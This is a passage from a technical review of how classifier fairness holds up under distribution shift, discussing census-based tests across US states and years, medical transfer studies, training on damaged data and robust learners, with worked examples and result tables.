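The covariate shift opens a gap of 0.3 in true positive rates, but an adversary with the same budget can open a gap of 0.6. It does this by moving 150 people with positive labels out of group 1's upper stratum, which lowers the group's true positive rate from 0.8 to 0.2. Half the people in each of group 1's strata then have a positive label, so the stratum no longer predicts repayment in that group. A lender who expects only the covariates to change would be training the classifier to withstand a different kind of shift.

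The last difficulty is choosing the radius without target data. Taskesen and colleagues tune it to work well on source data. Ehyaei and colleagues tie it to the sample size, which is reasonable for sampling error but not for change over time. They argue that real populations drift "in ways that are hard to characterize", and assume that the target lies inside the ball. *Fairness Transferability* also takes the limit on the shift as given, and suggests that future work could derive it from models of human behaviour and outside pressures.

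An auditor can instead find the smallest radius at which the gap reaches an unacceptable level. For the accurate rule in the four-cell population, the parity gap reaches 0.1 once 50 people in a thousand have moved. A lender could compare that radius with the distance between last year's applicants and this year's. This is easy with a few strata, but with dozens of covariates the estimated distance between two samples can be large even if the population hasn't changed.

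## Tests on real changes of population

In most experiments so far, researchers created the shift themselves by choosing which records went into the training set. Natural shifts are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which parts of the population have changed. The best-documented tests use US census surveys and hospital records.

### From one US state to another

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, wanted to replace the Adult income data, which more than 300 fairness papers had used. The data come from a 1994 survey and label people by whether their income exceeded $50,000. That threshold was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so few people in either group have a positive label. When they lowered the threshold to about $25,000, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more than it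 had at $50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness.

Their replacement draws on the American Community Survey and has five prediction tasks, each available for every state and every year from 2014 to 2018. The income task has ten features and covers about 1.66 million people in 2018.

To test a change of place, they trained decision-tree models on the income task in one state and applied them in the 49 others. They also tried a version with separate acceptance thresholds for each racial group, chosen to give demographic parity in the training state. With or without these thresholds, accuracy and the parity gap varied substantially between states, and either could get better or worse. Models that had parity in the training state often did not have it in other states.

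A fixed classifier's parity gap can change only if the distribution of covariates changes within a group. Apart from sampling noise, these failures must therefore come from natural within-group shifts, whatever else differs between the states.

Ding and colleagues also compared one model and adjustment for the whole country with a separate model and adjustment for each state. The separate models were more accurate, at 80.2 percent versus 79.2 percent. Combining the state models could have produced a national gap if Black people were concentrated in states with unusually high or low acceptance rates, but the gap was only 0.006. The reversal that can occur when fair sources are mixed was therefore negligible.

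### The same country four years later

The results varied much less over time. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant, both for the ordinary model and for models using each of three fairness methods.

They left the reason open, but a change in the label may be part of it. As wages rise, more people with the same job and education earn over $50,000. This changes $P(y \mid x,a)$ and can make a classifier less accurate, but it can't change whom the classifier accepts. The census tests in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* fit this explanation, since the label changed much more clearly within states over those years than any covariate did. That paper treats the change as label shift, but strict label shift would also change the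 distribution of any covariates that predict the label.

Four years of fairly steady economic growth are a mild test. A recession that put one group out of work faster than another would shift the covariates within groups, which could change the parity gap.

### Skin conditions and intensive care

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two medical tasks and tried to identify what had changed in each.

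The first task was to identify skin conditions from photographs, choosing from 26 named conditions and a category for everything else. The researchers trained an image model on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian cases.

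The second task was to predict, from the first 24 hours of data, whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source data came from 17,641 patients in general units of a Boston hospital, and the target data came from 10,442 patients in its heart units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the heart units. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than other age groups in the general units and better ones in the heart units.

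To diagnose the shifts, Schrouff and colleagues drew a graph of which variables affect which. For each variable, they weighted the source and target records so that its causes had the same distribution in both, and tested whether the variable's average still differed. If it did, the change from source to target had affected that variable directly. For photographs, they compared the outputs of a model trained on the source. When they compared the dermatology source with itself, the tests raised false alarms in 2 to 8.5 percent of cases, close to the intended 5 percent.

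| | Skin conditions | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | patients older in Colombia | patients older, and 65 percent male instead of 50 |
| Health and treatment | three conditions more or less common at the same age and sex | five other illnesses more or less common at the same age and sex; different treatments |
| Measurements | photographs differ for the same condition, age and sex | no direct change detected in lab results and vital signs |
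| Label, given everything else | not tested in this order | no change detected |

Both shifts were therefore mixtures of different types. Methods are usually designed for a single type: in *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts*, 19 of the 26 entries in the table of methods address only one.

If other illnesses and treatments count as covariates, the intensive care case looks like a change in group proportions combined with a within-group covariate shift, which makes it especially relevant to whether fairness holds when covariates shift. This classification is uncertain because a test can miss a real change, and because the data lacked the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main driver of all the variables.

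Correcting for fairness on the source data, from the general units, made the model less fair in the heart units. The researchers adjusted the model's predictions to equalize odds across age groups, which reduced the equalized odds gap in the general units almost to zero. In the heart units, the gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap between age groups rose to 11.4 points. A likely reason is that the correction offset a pattern of errors that was different in the heart units. Singh and colleagues' method of dropping the features that shift did not help either, because it would have left no usable features.

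### Telling the changes apart

A fairness result on a new population is hard to interpret unless someone measures the group proportions, the covariates within each group and $P(y \mid x,a)$ separately. Two changes can cancel each other, as the four-cell population shows. Suppose that the share of group 1 in the upper stratum falls from 50 to 20 percent, as before, and that the chance of a positive label in group 1's lower stratum also falls, from 0.2 to 0.05. Group 1 then looks like this:

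| Stratum | People | With $y=1$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper | 100 | 80 | accept |
| lower | 400 | 20 | reject |

The classifier accepts 80 of the 100 people with positive labels, so the true positive rate is 0.8, the same as in group 0. The covariate shift alone would have opened a gap of 0.3 between the groups' true positive rates, but the change in the labels happened to close it. The parity gap is still 0.3. A researcher who measured only equal opportunity would wrongly conclude that the classifier had stayed fair under a large covariate shift.

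Group proportions are the easiest part to measure, since they only require counting. For demographic parity, the relevant change in covariates is also easy to measure, because it appears in each group's acceptance rate. We can use the same rates to check whether the target was within the limits of a reweighting guarantee. If a group's rate goes from $p$ to $p'$, the average weight is $p'/p$ for accepted people and $(1-p')/(1-p)$ for rejected people. With group totals fixed, a change from 0.3 to 0.45 therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.5. If a classifier trained for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ became unfair on that target, the failure would not count against the guarantee, because the shift would have been larger than the guarantee covered.

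Measuring $P(y \mid x,a)$ requires labels from the target. One approach is to weight the source records to match the target's covariates within each group, then calculate the true positive rates that a pure covariate shift would produce. Any difference from the target's actual rates, beyond sampling noise and errors in the weights, comes from a change in $P(y \mid x,a)$. The dermatology tests can't be used this way. They check whether conditions became more common and whether photographs of the same condition changed, and either change can alter the chance of a condition given the photograph.

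*Domain Adaptive Decision Trees* (2023) adapts decision trees to other US states and compares the results with how well the covariate-shift assumption holds. Accuracy improved where the assumption held.

A test also needs to compare the robust method with an ordinary classifier and an ordinary fair classifier, and to measure all the gaps on new people from the source population as well. Otherwise the robust method can get credit for holding up under a shift that would not have harmed any classifier.

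### Training data with known faults

Some studies avoid the problem of diagnosis by damaging the training data in a known way and leaving the test data intact. Sharma and colleagues deleted 0 to 90 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive examples and 0 to 90 percent of its negative examples, in 100 combinations. Separately, they changed up to 90 percent of that group's positive labels to negative. They did this to four standard data sets and one artificial one, and trained nine fair classifiers on each resulting version.

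Many of the classifiers became less fair as the damage increased. Agarwal and colleagues' method and two methods that reweight the data before training stayed stable in both error and equalized odds. Plain logistic regression was also fairly stable, and often fairer than many of the fair classifiers.

The simpler of the two reweighting methods gives each combination of group and label the weight it would have if group and label were independent. Suppose the larger group has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and the smaller group has 500 of each. If the smaller group then loses nine tenths of its positives, only 9 percent of its remaining examples are positive. Reweighting makes the positive share 41 percent in both groups, which undoes much of the damage.

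This stability is little evidence of how the classifiers behave under covariate shift. Random deletion within a combination of group and label leaves the distribution of covariates in that combination unchanged, so it alters only group proportions and label rates. Neither affects the equalized odds of a fixed classifier, so the instability must come from training on the damaged data, which produces a different classifier.

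*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses similarly damaged data to study methods that remove group information. It deletes half or three quarters of the positive examples from the group that already has fewer of them, and compares the methods with ordinary training in 1,800 runs on tabular data. According to its subtitle, removing demographic information can create new bias.

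Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, tried to make a network fair by perturbing its parameters instead of the data. They argue that any shift has the same effect on the loss as some change in the parameters. Their training penalizes both the ordinary parity gap and how much each group's average prediction could rise if the parameters moved within a small radius.

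With one level of simulated shift, the results on two data sets were:

| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult parity gap | Census income accuracy | Census income parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.1% | 0.151 | 78.0% | 0.035 |
| With a parity penalty | 80.6% | 0.038 | 77.8% | 0.023 |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 0.008 | 75.7% | 0.020 |
| Perturbed parameters | 78.8% | 0.004 | 74.2% | 0.018 |

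The new method had the smallest gap on both datasets, but on the census data it was 3.6 points less accurate than the parity penalty and its gap was only 0.005 smaller. Jiang and colleagues report that it mostly achieved a better trade-off than competing methods under real shifts too. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because the chosen radius isn't tied to the size of the shift. A large change in the population may correspond to a change in the parameters far outside that radius.

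### Robust learners in other states

No test of Mandal and colleagues' method on a natural shift appears to have been published. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* included the method in its comparison, but with a simulated shift. The closest tests are in two studies from 2026, which train related learners on data from California and test them on data from other states.

Taturyan and colleagues included in their comparison a learner that minimizes the worst loss over different group proportions, with a penalty on the fairness gap. They trained on 80,000 Californians, with race as the protected attribute, and tested on the income task in 11 other states. They trained most of the methods with a fairness tolerance of 0.01. For the learner robust to group proportions, the table shows results with the penalty that gave the smallest gap.

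| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.1% | 0.122 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 76.0% | 0.079 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 0.040 |
| Taturyan and colleagues' method | 76.4% | 0.052 |
| Robust to group proportions | 75.8% | 0.048 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.006 |

Apart from Shifty, the methods with a tolerance of 0.01 had gaps four to eight times that size. Differences in group proportions can't explain this. Some of the excess may be sampling noise, since up to 95 percent of a state's residents were White, leaving few people in the other groups. Some classifiers may also have exceeded the tolerance even among Californians who weren't in the training data. The rest must come from differences within the racial groups, which robustness to changes in group proportions does not cover.

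Giving everyone the same prediction is right for 63 percent of people on the national version of this task, according to Ding and colleagues, so Shifty was probably treating nearly everyone alike. That makes its small gap less impressive. The other fair methods were at least as accurate as plain logistic regression, so fairness did not visibly reduce accuracy in the new states.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, tested a learner closer to point reweighting. In its simplest form, it minimizes the average loss plus $\kappa$ times the average amount by which losses exceed that average. This sum equals the worst average loss over all reweightings in which no two people's weights differ by more than $\kappa$ times the uniform weight. The method applies such a measure at several levels, and between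 groups it penalizes differences in their losses. Unlike Mandal and colleagues' method, it doesn't require a fairness gap to stay small under every reweighting.

The task was to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. In each of 100 runs, Dentcheva and Tian trained on 20,000 Californians and tested on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. The fairness measure is the lowest true positive rate among five racial groups divided by the highest, so 1 is perfectly fair. F1 measures classification quality, and higher is better.

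| Method | Fairness, California | Fairness, other seven states | F1, California | F1, other seven states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The robust learner kept most of its advantage outside California, while Agarwal and colleagues' method lost its advantage there. This is the most encouraging result for reweighting-robust training on a natural shift, but it is weak evidence of robustness because the ordinary classifier was no less fair in the other states than in California.

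With sex as the protected attribute, there was hardly any unfairness to remove. A test at the 5 percent level found unequal true positive rates in 6.5 percent of cases for the ordinary classifier and 4.9 percent for the robust one. A perfectly fair classifier would fail such a test about 5 percent of the time.

Dentcheva and Tian did not separate covariate shift from changes in $P(y \mid x,a)$, but the F1 scores suggest that both were present. The robust learner scored higher than the ordinary classifier in five states and lower in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people had coverage. Those three states had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, while the other five had. A person with the same income and family could therefore qualify in California but not in Texas. This difference changes $P(y \mid x,a)$, so the experiment was not a clean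 test of covariate shift.

Newer benchmarks include natural shifts but don't always measure fairness gaps. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large models pre-trained for tabular data and compares them with 30 other methods. Its tests include three transfers of the income task between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. It reports the accuracy of the worst group, with groups defined by a label and a protected or other attribute. As in Konti and colleagues' experiments, that accuracy limits the equalized odds gaps but not the parity gap.
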